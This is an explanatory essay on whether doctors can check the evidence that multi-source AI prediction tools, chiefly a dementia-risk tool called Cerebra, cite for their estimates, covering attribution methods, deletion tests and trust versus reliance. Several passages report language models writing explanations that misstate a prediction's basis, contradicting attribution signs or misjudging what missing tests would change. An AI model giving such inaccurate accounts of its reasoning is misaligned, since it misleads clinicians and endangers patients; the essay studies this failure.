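# Can clinicians check the evidence an AI prediction tool cites, and does agreeing with it change their judgement?

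## The tool, the patient record and four questions about cited evidence

A multi-source prediction tool is software that estimates a patient's risk or diagnosis from two or more kinds of medical data, such as diagnosis codes, doctors' notes and scans. Some of these tools also list findings about the patient that supposedly support the estimate, so that a doctor can examine the reasons for it. *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, Cerebra, which estimates the chance that an older person will be diagnosed with dementia within the next one to three years. How much the list helps a doctor depends on what the doctor can check it against and what a successful check proves.

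### What the record contains and what the tool takes from it

A patient record is everything a health service stores about a patient. *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026), the official US list of data for exchange between health systems, gives a fair idea of what a record contains. It has separate classes for problems (diagnoses and other health concerns), medications, laboratory results, vital signs, diagnostic imaging and clinical notes, and a class of health assessments that includes mental and cognitive status.

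Much of this material has labelled fields. A problem has dates of onset, diagnosis and resolution, and a status, so a reader can tell a current illness from one that ended years ago. A laboratory result has a unit, a reference range and a specimen collection time. The diagnosis attached to a visit has a code from a standard vocabulary, so two hospitals can record the same disease the same way.

The US list, by contrast, describes clinical notes as "narrative patient data" and names eight types, including the discharge summary and the progress note. Provenance fields record the author's name, role and organisation and the time of writing, but only for the note as a whole. The reader has to work out from the wording alone whom a particular sentence is about, when the event happened, and whether the writer meant it as a finding or a worry. The list has a class for relatives' illnesses, family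 health history, but a doctor can still mention a husband's illness in the middle of his wife's progress note, often for good reason.

Few prediction tools read notes. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, audited 177 studies that compared a multi-source model with a single-source one, 81 from an earlier review and 96 from a sample of records from 2025 and 2026. Imaging was an input in 88.9% of the older studies and an estimated 85.4% of the newer ones, structured clinical data in 82.7% and 78.3%, and free text in only 7.4% and 9.6%. The typical model combined two sources, and no study had evaluated its model prospectively, on patients whose outcomes had not yet occurred. Cerebra is unusual because it uses coded records, notes and, at most of its sites, brain or retinal scans. This gives a doctor more evidence to look at but also more to verify,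 because a code, a sentence and a region of a scan can each mislead in a different way.

The tool shows a risk estimate and, below it, the cited factors, which are the patient-specific findings it displays as reasons for its prediction, such as "diabetes". For each cited factor, it shows supporting evidence, which is the sentence, value or image region that backs the factor. Cerebra's dashboard also suggests actions. A cited factor is usually a short label, and its supporting evidence is usually a fragment of something longer. Errors can occur in producing either one.

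### One patient, four questions

In an invented example, a family doctor opens the tool during a routine visit by a 76-year-old woman. It estimates her risk of a dementia diagnosis within three years at 62%. That is about eleven times the rate in the New York test data that Liu and colleagues used for Cerebra's three-year predictions, where 5.55% of the samples were positive.

The tool cites diabetes, white-matter changes on MRI (bright patches that often indicate disease of the brain's small blood vessels) and a "memory complaint". Its evidence for the complaint is five words from a progress note, "increasingly forgetful since the autumn". The full sentence reads, "Tired and sleeping badly; husband increasingly forgetful since the autumn, and she now manages his tablets."

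A cited factor matches the record if it has the right person, value, date and status. Her diabetes matches, because the record has a current diagnosis code and a prescription for it. The white-matter changes also match, because the radiologist's report describes them. The memory complaint does not match, because it is her husband's. The quotation is accurate word for word, and a doctor who searched for those five words would find them in her record, in a colleague's note with the right date. The doctor would notice the error only by reading the sentence from its beginning.

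One question is whether the cited factor is relevant, meaning that it would, if true, bear on the outcome the tool predicts. A memory complaint is relevant to a prediction of dementia. Memory loss and confusion were prominent in the evidence that Cerebra extracted from the last year before a diagnosis, although Liu and colleagues also call memory complaints common and nonspecific, and point out that only some patients who have them later develop dementia. A doctor can judge relevance from the label alone, without opening the note, so a false factor can seem as relevant as a true one.

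The question of faithfulness is whether the evidence shown drove the tool's prediction. A simple test would be to delete the sentence about the husband and run the tool again. If the estimate falls from 62% to 35%, the tool has counted his forgetfulness as hers, and both the reason and the number are wrong. If it falls only to 61%, the reason is still wrong, but the number is based on her diabetes, her scan and the other inputs, and may be sound.

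*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the same distinction for language models that answer questions using retrieved documents and cite them. In one of its examples, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and attaches two citations. Both documents may well confirm the answer, but a model could produce "Berlin" from its training alone and add the citations afterwards. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. It conjectures that judging this requires examining the process that produced the citation as well as the citation itself, and the doctor using the dashboard can't see that process.

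The question of alignment is whether the cited factor agrees with the doctor's own reading of the patient. Here it does. At each of her last two visits, the woman asked the same question twice within ten minutes, and the doctor has wondered about her memory since, so "memory complaint" is what the doctor expected to see.

So the factor is relevant and fits the doctor's suspicion, but it is false. The suspicion may still be correct, because the repeated questions were observed in this patient. But the note contains no information about her memory, so the doctor should not treat it as a second, independent sign.

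The four questions also take very different amounts of effort to answer. A doctor can judge alignment from a glance at the screen, and relevance from medical knowledge they already have. Checking a record match means opening the note and reading around the quotation. A doctor who cannot rerun or inspect the model cannot check faithfulness at all. In a ten-minute appointment, doctors will tend to rely on the easier checks in place of the harder ones. Liu and colleagues asked clinicians to rate Cerebra's evidence, and even their questionnaire, which covered accuracy, relevance and alignment, had no item on whether the evidence affected the prediction.

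Mix-ups between family members occur in practice. In autumn 2024, Huang, Jelich and colleagues studied 17 Toronto-area family doctors who had used AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note (*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, 2026). One doctor described a man who mentioned during his own appointment that his wife's leg hurt. The software could not attribute the complaint to her and put it in his note. Ten of the 17 doctors described broadly similar unintended content.

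The Toronto error occurred one step earlier than the error in the invented example, where the note is correct and the tool misreads it. In Toronto, the draft note was wrong. If a doctor signed such a note without correcting it, a prediction tool that later cited "leg pain" would match the record. Matching the record therefore doesn't establish that the cited evidence is true of the patient.

Small changes to the invented case pull the four questions further apart.

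| What the tool cites | Matches the record? | Relevant to dementia? | Moved the prediction? | Agrees with the doctor's reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Memory complaint", from the sentence about her husband; the estimate falls to 35% without it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An ingrown toenail that a surgeon treated in 2015 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Diabetes, which a language model added to the list after another program had computed the risk without it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
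| White-matter changes, which the doctor had dismissed as ordinary ageing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aluminium saucepans, from a note on her home life; the doctor wrongly believes that they cause dementia | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The table shows that a yes to any one of the four questions does not guarantee a yes to any of the others. The toenail entry looks irrelevant, but a statistical model could give it weight if people who see doctors often also have more diagnoses on file. The problem with the diabetes entry is harder to catch, because the doctor has every reason to agree with it and nothing on the screen would show that it did not drive the estimate.

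The white-matter row deserves the most attention because the disagreement there is useful. The finding is real, it matters, and the tool used it, but the doctor had set it aside. A doctor who judged evidence by its alignment with their own view would reject the only item on the list that could have improved the decision.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get it wrong

A doctor's trust in the tool is separate from their reliance on it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, use the word "trust" to mean an attitude, a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty, based on what a person expects of the system's performance. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far a decision moves towards the tool's output. If the doctor would have put the woman's risk at 30% unaided and writes down 55% after seeing the tool's 62%, the estimate has moved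 25 of the 32 points towards the tool's, however much trust the doctor reports.

People have reasons other than trust for following advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risks. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians trusted the diagnostic advice from some versions of an AI aid less than they trusted the Centor score, a familiar clinical rule for sore throats, but they were more likely to agree with the AI's advice.

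Most studies that measure clinicians' trust in AI rely on self-report. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 57 measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour such as adopting or overriding the AI's output, and only 6 measured calibration, such as how often trust was appropriate (a study could use more than one method). The reviewers warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately. The same caution applies when clinicians rate the cited evidence as accurate and say they agree with it, because these opinions about a display do not show what the clinicians then decided.

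Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, uses the same definitions and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Counting how often clinicians agree with a tool cannot show this, because the count includes agreement with both correct and incorrect advice. Parasuraman and Riley wrote about this pair of errors in 1997 as the misuse and disuse of automation. Medical authors sometimes write of overtrust and undertrust instead. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, for example, uses these terms to explain why clinicians accept bad advice or ignore good advice. This usage makes it easy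 to confuse trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is an act.

A doctor could make either error with the 76-year-old woman. If her husband's forgetfulness raised the tool's estimate from 35% to 62%, a doctor who then raises their own estimate to 55% has over-relied on the tool, partly because it agreed with what they already suspected. If the sentence about her husband made almost no difference, a doctor who discovers the mix-up and discards the whole estimate may have under-relied. That doctor checked the evidence properly but drew the wrong conclusion, because a failed record match does not show how much the factor affected the estimate.

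It is also hard to call a probability right or wrong. If she never develops dementia, 62% may still have been a reasonable estimate, because about 38 of every hundred patients given that score by a well-calibrated tool will not be diagnosed. Researchers avoid this problem by using past cases with known outcomes, or advice they have deliberately made incorrect, but her doctor has to make a decision about one patient before the outcome is known.

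This affects patient safety. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' decisions became substantially worse when the AI's recommendation was incorrect, and that clinicians often could not reliably tell when it was. If this patient's clinician relies too much on the tool, she could face needless tests and a frightening conversation about a disease she shows little sign of, but relying on it too little could delay the assessment she needs.

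## How the tool arrives at its evidence, and whether that evidence moved the prediction

In Cerebra, the risk score and the evidence listed under it come from partly separate processes, so a doctor who sees "memory complaint" under a risk of 62% can't be sure that the complaint helped to produce the number. Liu and colleagues use conventional statistical models, trained on past patients, to estimate risk, and large language models to label the findings, set the final score and write the explanation. They had good reason to divide the work this way, because when they gave general-purpose language models the same New York patients' data and asked for three-year risks, the best one reached an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.80 for Cerebra. (AUROC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who later gets the diagnosis than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5.)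 But the division also means that the reasons shown to the doctor can differ from those used in the calculation, and this can happen at every stage.

### From the record to the screen

Cerebra has a separate program, which Liu and colleagues call an agent, for each kind of data. The records agent uses diagnosis codes, prescriptions, laboratory results and demographic details. The New York records contained 473,841 distinct features, which the researchers reduced to 4,447 by merging related codes. The agent arranges these in a grid with a row for each day and a column for each feature, and a trained model estimates risk from the grid. The agent then ranks the features by importance and passes the top ones to a language model, which labels each as a positive, neutral or negative risk factor.

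Both the ranking and the label can differ from how the model calculated a patient's risk. Liu and colleagues call the importance scores "model-attributed" but give no formula for them. Some common scores of this type measure how much a model uses a feature across all patients, so diabetes could rank high and still make little difference to one woman's estimate. The language model assigns its label according to the feature's "directional association with dementia risk", which could mean the direction in the trained model or the direction in the medical literature, and the two can differ. If people who take statins also see their doctors more often, and so have more chances to be diagnosed, the trained model may have learned to raise the risk for a statin prescription, whatever the literature suggests about the drug.

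The notes agent joins all of a patient's notes into one text and converts each sentence into a list of numbers. A neural network gives each sentence an attention weight, which sets how much it contributes to a numerical summary of the text, and uses that summary to estimate the risk. The most heavily weighted sentences become the evidence. An attention weight doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the estimate, so "reports memory loss" and "denies memory loss" could both score highly. Liu and colleagues therefore use a language model to label the sentences positive, neutral or negative. These labels reflect the language model's reading, and the neural network may have used a sentence in the opposite way, or hardly at all. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEMON*, a paper on explaining multi-source models, that high attention does not necessarily indicate causal importance.

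For brain scans, the image agent runs software that divides the MRI into anatomical regions and measures the volume of each. The risk model receives only these volumes. The agent then highlights the regions whose volumes ranked highest in importance. A doctor who sees a highlighted hippocampus, a region involved in memory, may look there for a lesion, but the model used only its volume. In the invented example, the 76-year-old woman's white-matter changes would reach Cerebra mainly through the radiologist's report, which the notes agent reads along with the clinical notes.

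The summary agent then combines the estimates through a short debate. The agent with the highest estimate makes a proposal. Liu and colleagues instruct the language model to argue why the risk might be elevated, and to make a strong case because dementia is rare. In a second prompt, the model represents the agents with lower estimates and compares the proposal with their evidence. It then chooses a final score under fixed rules. The score should be close to the highest estimate if the evidence for raising the risk is strong, close to the lowest if there is too little evidence, and otherwise the average. Direct mention of a memory deficit counts as strong evidence, but diabetes, hypertension and smoking do not. The final risk can't go above the highest estimate or below the lowest.

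The language model also consults what Liu and colleagues call a medical notebook, a set of lessons drawn from earlier incorrect predictions. It has instructions to give these lessons significant weight, and one relevant lesson can push the score towards either end of the range. In a test, adding six lessons raised the AUROC from 0.746 to 0.760. The lessons influence the score, but they come from other patients and are not findings about the patient being assessed. They can also conflict with the other rules. The instructions for writing the notebook use diabetes as an example of a factor that contributes to higher risk, but the debate prompt rules it out as strong evidence.

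The cited evidence arguably does affect Cerebra's scores. Liu and colleagues compared the debate with taking the lowest, highest or average of the agents' estimates, and the debate gave better predictions than any of them. The estimates going in were the same, so the improvement must have come from how the language model used the evidence and the notebook. This is good evidence that the text affects predictions across a group of patients, but it cannot show which finding mattered for one patient. In their other experiments, they withheld whole sources, such as all the notes, rather than individual findings.

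### One misread sentence, followed to the final score

Suppose the records agent estimates the invented patient's risk at 0.35, the notes agent at 0.62 and the image agent at 0.20. The notes agent has given a large weight to the sentence about her husband's forgetfulness, and the language model has labelled that sentence as a memory complaint that raises her risk.

The notes agent has the highest estimate, so it makes the proposal. In response, the records agent can cite her diabetes and the image agent can cite her brain volumes, but neither has any information about whose memory the note describes. The rules treat a direct mention of a memory deficit as strong evidence, so the language model sets the final score at 0.62, the top of the range.

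Suppose someone deletes the sentence and runs the tool again. The notes agent's estimate falls only to 0.50, because her notes still contain the radiologist's report and other material. Without a direct mention of memory loss, the language model rates the remaining evidence as middling and takes the average.

| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Notes agent | 0.62 | 0.50 |
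| Image agent | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average of the agents' estimates | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Language model's verdict on the evidence | Strong | Middling |
| Final risk | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Without the sentence, the notes agent's estimate fell by 12 points and the final risk by 27. The sentence had counted twice, first as an input to the trained model and again when the language model classified it as strong evidence. An importance score calculated inside the notes agent would leave out the second effect, which is larger, at 15 points. The size of the fall also depends on how the language model classifies the remaining evidence, and there are only a few possible classifications. If it had classified that evidence as too weak, the final risk would have dropped to about 0.20.

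The limits on the final score give some protection, because no argument in the debate can raise the predicted risk above the highest estimate. They don't help when the misread sentence is in the source that sets the upper limit, as it is here. The agent with the highest estimate always makes the proposal, so an error that inflates a source's estimate also makes that source's agent more likely to be the one that makes it.

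### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution is a method that gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. The best-known version uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised in the 1950s for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For an input $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, its Shapley value is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

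Here $S$ is any group of the other inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction from that group alone. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction from adding input $i$ to the group. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

A much simpler tool might use only diabetes and a memory complaint. It would give a risk of 10% with neither, 15% with diabetes alone, 20% with the memory complaint alone and 40% with both. Diabetes adds 5 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 12.5 points. The memory complaint adds 10 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted second, which averages 17.5. The two values sum to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%. Shapley values always add up in this way, which makes them attractive for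 a display that breaks a risk into parts.

Shapley values do not, however, show a doctor how the prediction would change if a finding turned out to be false. Without the memory complaint, this tool's risk falls from 40% to 15%, a drop of 25 points, although the complaint's Shapley value is 17.5. Without diabetes it falls by 20 points, although the Shapley value is 12.5. Both sets of numbers are correct. They differ because the two findings reinforce each other, and removing either one removes all the extra risk they produce together, while the Shapley values divide that extra risk between them. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the scores from another family of attribution methods match the effect of removing any set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, which means that each input adds the same amount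 whatever the others are.

Duplicated information causes the opposite problem. The invented patient's diabetes appears in her record both as a diagnosis code and as a prescription. Suppose a tool gives a risk of 10% with neither of these and 30% with either one or both. Deleting only one of them leaves the risk at 30%, because the other is still there. Each has a Shapley value of 10 percentage points. A doctor who learned only that removing the diabetes code had no effect could wrongly conclude that the tool had ignored the patient's diabetes.

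Calculating exact Shapley values requires a prediction for every possible combination of inputs. Six data sources have a manageable 64 combinations, but Cerebra's 4,447 coded features have far too many, so a tool of that size has to use a shortcut or an approximation. The calculation also needs a way to represent an absent input. Most models can't run with a missing input, so the software substitutes something, such as the average value among other patients, and the choice of substitute can change the result.

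### Testing faithfulness by deletion

Faithfulness is whether the evidence shown moved the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Kamalov (2026) draws this distinction in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, as Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier.

Liu and colleagues' test of Cerebra's reasoning measured something close to plausibility. For each of 482 New York patients whom Cerebra had rated high-risk, they found a report that a clinician had written on or after the date of diagnosis. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from the clinician's report and from Cerebra's, answered them using each report in turn, and counted how often the answers matched. Cerebra's reports agreed with the clinicians' more than GPT-4o's did. But a report could do well on this test by mentioning everything a neurologist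 would mention, including findings that had no effect on Cerebra's risk score.

A deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The tester ranks the inputs by their claimed importance, removes them from the top down, and records how far the prediction falls. A steep fall suggests that the ranking picked out inputs the model used. Removing almost any input disturbs a model somewhat, so the test needs a comparison. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports one for a model that classifies heart rhythms from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Deleting the 20% of features that the explanation ranked highest cut the model's confidence by 42.6%, while the same test with a random ranking cut it by 12.4%.

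LEMON applies this kind of probing to models with several sources. It treats the model as a sealed box and divides each source into parts, such as patches of an image, words of a note or individual vital signs. It hides random combinations of parts, records the prediction each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

$$g(z)=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j z_j$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if part $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fitting procedure penalises complexity in such a way that a whole source drops out if it adds little, and so do minor parts within the sources that remain. The result is a share for each source and a ranking of the parts within it.

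Qin and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to the predictions of a model that combines chest X-rays with the reason for the scan and the patient's vital signs. Over 24 cases, the image contributed an average of 68%, the text 26% and the vital signs 6%. In some cases the text dominated because the doctor who requested the scan had already named the finding, so the prediction partly repeated the doctor's own suspicion. The researchers also compared the highlighted image regions with areas that radiologists had marked, and in the median case the highlights covered 97% of the marked area. This suggests that the explanations are plausible, but an explanation can highlight the right part of an image even when the model сused the wrong part.

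### The same case explained twice

An explanation that passes a deletion test may still change when someone runs the method again. Qin and colleagues measured stability by explaining the same predictions repeatedly and correlating the rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. LEMON averaged 0.68 with one model and 0.60 with another. In the same experiments, its deletion scores were close to those of DIME, the best rival method, at 1.10 against 1.28 with the first model and 1.37 against 1.41 with the second. DIME's stability was 0.92 with the first model and 0.55 with the second, but with the first it needed about 67 times as many queries as LEMON.

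These stability figures come from models that answer questions about everyday photographs, and the X-ray experiment has no equivalent, so they don't show how much a dementia tool's list would change. But the causes of the variation also apply to medical tools. Qin and colleagues attribute it to random sampling and correlated inputs, and a medical record contains many correlated inputs. If a diagnosis, its drug and its blood test all carry the same information, the drug may rank highly in one run and the blood test in the next. A dashboard that shows only the top few factors could then give a doctor different reasons on different days for the same patient and the same risk.

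In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) evaluated 12 attribution methods on ECG models. These methods produce heatmaps that colour the parts of the heartbeat said to matter. According to the abstract, the study used 873,710 recordings from nine diagnostic classes, with each recording reduced to a single typical heartbeat. *From signal to bedside*, a letter responding to it (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026), reports that the study covered more than 1.5 million maps. When Arends and colleagues retrained the model from a different random starting point, the new maps had a mean correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65 with the old ones. The maps also depended only partly on what the model had learned. This is a more basic failure, because a map that would look much the same for an untrained model cannot explain the trained one.

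The low correlation between the maps from retrained models is hard to interpret, because two models that start from different random points may reach similar accuracy by using different features. If so, their maps could differ and each still be faithful to its own model. The differences are still a practical problem for doctors, because a routine software update could change the reasons given for the predictions while leaving the predictions almost unchanged.

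Assessments of Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used heatmap methods, depend heavily on the test used. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that in the Arends study, disturbing the regions Grad-CAM highlighted reduced the model's performance only slightly, which suggests that the model was not using them much. Yet *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) had compared 11 methods and ranked Grad-CAM best on all three of its measures, one of which was a form of deletion test. It also found that LIME and KernelSHAP, which work reasonably well on ordinary images, did poorly on ECGs.

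The Arends study has far more maps and attribution tests, but Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it used data from one centre and one type of model. This suggests that a good result for a method on one model does not transfer to another. It fits the recommendation in *Signal or noise?* that developers use attribution cautiously and support it with sanity checks specific to the task. For Cerebra, those checks would have to cover the records, notes and image agents separately, and then the debate.

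### Building the weights into the prediction

Another approach is to design the model so that its weights are visible from the start. Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, did this for intensive-care patients, using structured measurements, clinical notes and chest X-rays. Their model has ten routes from data to prediction. Each source has a route of its own, six routes carry one source as interpreted in the light of another, and one route combines all of them. The prediction for a condition comes from the sum

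$$d=\sum_r R_r\,\alpha_r\,e_r$$

where $e_r$ is the content of route $r$, $\alpha_r$ is how strongly the route is active in this patient, and $R_r$ is how much it counts for this condition.

These weights are part of the calculation, so they can't differ from it as a description written afterwards can. But they don't fully explain the prediction. Each weight multiplies a list of 128 numbers, and the numbers in a heavily weighted route may do little to push the prediction either way. Each weight also covers a whole source or combination of sources. The 76-year-old woman's doctor could learn from a large weight on the notes route that her notes mattered, but not whether the sentence about her husband did.

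Hooman and colleagues also ran a deletion test on whole sources, switching off every route that used the notes, or every route that used the X-rays, without retraining the model. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. For acute cerebrovascular disease, mainly stroke, F1 was 0.61 with everything available, 0.60 without X-rays and 0.12 without notes. Predictions of high blood pressure hardly needed either source, with an F1 of 0.61 in all three conditions. Predictions of respiratory failure depended on the X-rays, with F1 falling from 0.63 to 0.51 without them but only to 0.62 without notes.

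Hooman and colleagues suspect that the stroke result reflects a shortcut or a noisy signal in the notes. But a good model should also depend on the notes, because they may describe a patient's weakness, slurred speech or brain scan, while a chest X-ray does not show a stroke. The deletion test showed that the predictions needed the notes. It removed the whole source rather than individual sentences, so it can't show whether the model was using a description of symptoms or a phrase that reveals the diagnosis.

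The results for predicting death in intensive care show another limit of deletion. The AUROC was 0.80 with all the sources, 0.74 without X-rays, and 0.76 with only the structured measurements. Removing the X-rays alone seemed to lower performance more than removing both the X-rays and the notes. The margins of error overlap, so this may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if a model that has always had three sources behaves oddly when it gets two. Part of the drop in a deletion test can come from giving the model an input unlike any in its training, and the tester may mistake that part for a sign that the missing evidence was important.

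### When a source is missing

Patients often lack some of the kinds of data that a model learned from. Brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, are expensive, and many people decline a lumbar puncture. Kamalov asked what happens to explanations in these cases. The study used 307 people with mild cognitive impairment from a long-running North American research cohort, all with complete data from six sources. Within three years, 91 of them had developed Alzheimer's dementia. Kamalov trained models to predict this outcome, then hid every possible combination of four of the sources: MRI, amyloid scans, spinal-fluid tests and genotype. Because the hidden data existed, Kamalov could restore them and see what they would have changed.

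Kamalov compared five ways for a model to handle the gap, including filling in the average value, filling in several estimates based on the patient's other data, and filling in the average with a flag marking the value as missing. Kamalov then calculated a Shapley value for each source and measured the share of the total, ignoring signs, that went to missing sources, which the paper calls phantom attribution. If cognitive tests had a value of +10, MRI +8 and an absent amyloid scan −2, the scan's share would be 2 out of 20, or 10%.

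Under all five strategies, some of the attribution went to absent sources. The share was between 12% and 23% on average, and between 28% and 45% when all four sources were missing. Adding a flag gave the lowest share. The problem was hard to detect from the models' accuracy, because their average AUROC fell only from about 0.91 on complete data to between 0.88 and 0.90 with data missing.

An explanation can appear free of phantom attribution because of how the developer defined an absent input. When the models filled gaps with the average value, and the Shapley calculation also used the average to stand for "absent", phantom attribution was exactly zero, but only because swapping one value for an identical one changed nothing. When Kamalov used a sample of real patients as the reference instead, the share of phantom attribution rose to 18%.

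Whether phantom attribution is unfaithful is debatable. Kamalov holds that a faithful method should give an absent source no credit. But the credit is accurate in a narrow sense, because the value substituted for the missing source did affect the calculation. The harm comes when a display presents this as a statement about the patient, such as "amyloid scan: lowers risk", for someone who never had the scan.

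Cerebra avoids one form of the problem by running only the agents for which a patient has data. If a patient has no MRI, the debate includes no image estimate. Data can still be missing within a source. If nobody ordered a blood test, for example, its cell in the records grid is empty, and the trained model has to handle that somehow.

Kamalov's second experiment is directly relevant to the labels that Cerebra's language models write. Four language models received the predictions and the attributions, with their signs, and wrote 51,200 short reports for a memory-clinic doctor. Across prompts, the three smaller, openly available models contradicted the sign in roughly 12% to 14% of their statements about direction, for instance by saying that a finding raised the risk when the attribution showed that the finding lowered it. With the simplest prompt, 57% of their reports contained at least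 one such contradiction. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger commercial model, made two errors in 4,228 statements.

A strong language model can therefore copy a direction almost perfectly when its input includes one, but the attention weights in Cerebra's notes agent have no direction. A better language model would read the sentence about the husband more accurately, and might well notice whose memory it describes. It still could not report whether the sentence raised or lowered the trained network's prediction, because its input doesn't contain that information.

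The reports also gave poor advice about further tests, which matters for a dashboard that suggests actions. When the smaller models' reports commented on a missing test, 71% of the comments were that getting it would change the assessment. Restoring the real data moved the prediction by 10 points or more in only 26% of those cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to understate the effect of missing tests, and only 17% of its statements about them were correct under the simplest prompt, which didn't specify what to write. Kamalov then added a program that checked each statement by rerunning the prediction and sent the wrong ones back for correction. Accuracy rose to 69% for the smaller models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

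### What a doctor cannot learn from the chart

That correction worked because the program could rerun the model, which a doctor with only the patient record cannot do. The doctor can use the record to confirm that the woman has diabetes, but not to check the tool's faithfulness, which here means whether its estimate would have been lower without the diabetes.

The doctor also cannot tell from the record whether the model treated a finding as raising or lowering the risk, or whether something missing from the list, such as a lesson in the notebook, affected the prediction more than anything on it. More time and experience would not help. An expert who reads the whole progress note will discover that the forgetfulness is the husband's, but will not know whether the corrected risk is 61%, 35% or 20%.

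Doctors can occasionally catch a false reason by checking the patient's record. If an explanation cites a normal amyloid scan, a doctor can quickly find out that the patient never had one. One report in Kamalov's study treated four missing tests as reassuring negative results, and anyone who looked for those results would have noticed. But they could not have told from the record how much the substitute values had affected the prediction.

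If the display includes each agent's estimate, the doctor can also work out roughly what the risk would be without the notes agent. Cerebra keeps the final risk between the agents' lowest and highest estimates, so the woman's risk would have to lie between the image agent's 0.20 and the records agent's 0.35. This deletion test is rough, and it removes the whole source, including the radiologist's report and every accurate note, along with the misread sentence.

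## Whether a cited factor matches the patient record

A doctor can check record match, unlike faithfulness, by opening the chart. This involves several checks, and a factor can pass most of them and still be wrong. The finding has to be in the record, with the right person, value, unit and date. Its status also has to be right, meaning the note's writer did not deny the finding, describe it as over, or merely suspect it.

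The 76-year-old woman's record could produce each of these failures.

| Check | What the tool cites | What her record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding exists | "Previous stroke" | No mention of a stroke; a language model inferred one from her aspirin |
| Right person | "Alzheimer's disease" | "Mother had Alzheimer's disease" |
| Right value and unit | "Low vitamin B12, 180 pg/mL" | 180 pmol/L, which is about 244 pg/mL and within the usual range |
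| Right date | "Fall last month" | A note from last month that mentions a fall in 2017 |
| Not negated | "Hallucinations" | "No hallucinations or delusions" |
| Not historical | "Depression" | "Depression after her sister died in 1998, full recovery" |
| Not merely suspected | "Mini-stroke" | "Possible mini-stroke, refer to clinic"; the clinic later diagnosed migraine |

Doctors would catch most of these errors by reading the full sentence or result, but they would need a second document to catch the last one. A doctor who sees the words "possible mini-stroke" quoted on a dashboard can't tell from them that a clinic letter settled whether the patient had one.

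Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, found that software, too, checks statements about a patient more accurately when it has more context. For each statement, their program retrieves related facts from the patient's notes and passes them to a language model, which decides whether they support it. The number of facts retrieved affected accuracy more than any other setting they varied, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware allowed. The program also did better when it searched the whole record instead of only the current hospital stay.

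Some cited factors are conclusions that can't be checked against a single entry in the record. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Error-Free EHRs* that notes often describe an interpreted state, while the coded tables hold the measurements behind it. "Poorly controlled diabetes" matches the woman's record only if her blood-sugar results meet some threshold, and the doctor has to know which threshold the tool used. A factor can also link two events wrongly. In an example from Chung and colleagues, an AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. The patient did have a breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes it was for a procedure.

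### When the record itself is wrong

A factor can pass every check in the table and still be false of the patient, as with the Toronto man's leg pain. Suppose a doctor wrote "previous stroke" in the woman's notes by mistake in 2019, colleagues pasted the paragraph into four later notes, and a neurologist established in 2021 that she had never had a stroke. A tool that cites the stroke could quote any of the five notes. A doctor who opens two or three of them will find the same words each time and may mistake copies of one error for separate observations.

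Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own software, which treats everything in the record as true. After clinicians correct an error in a newer note, the software can still retrieve older notes that contain it. A human checker can be misled in the same way unless they happen to open the neurologist's letter.

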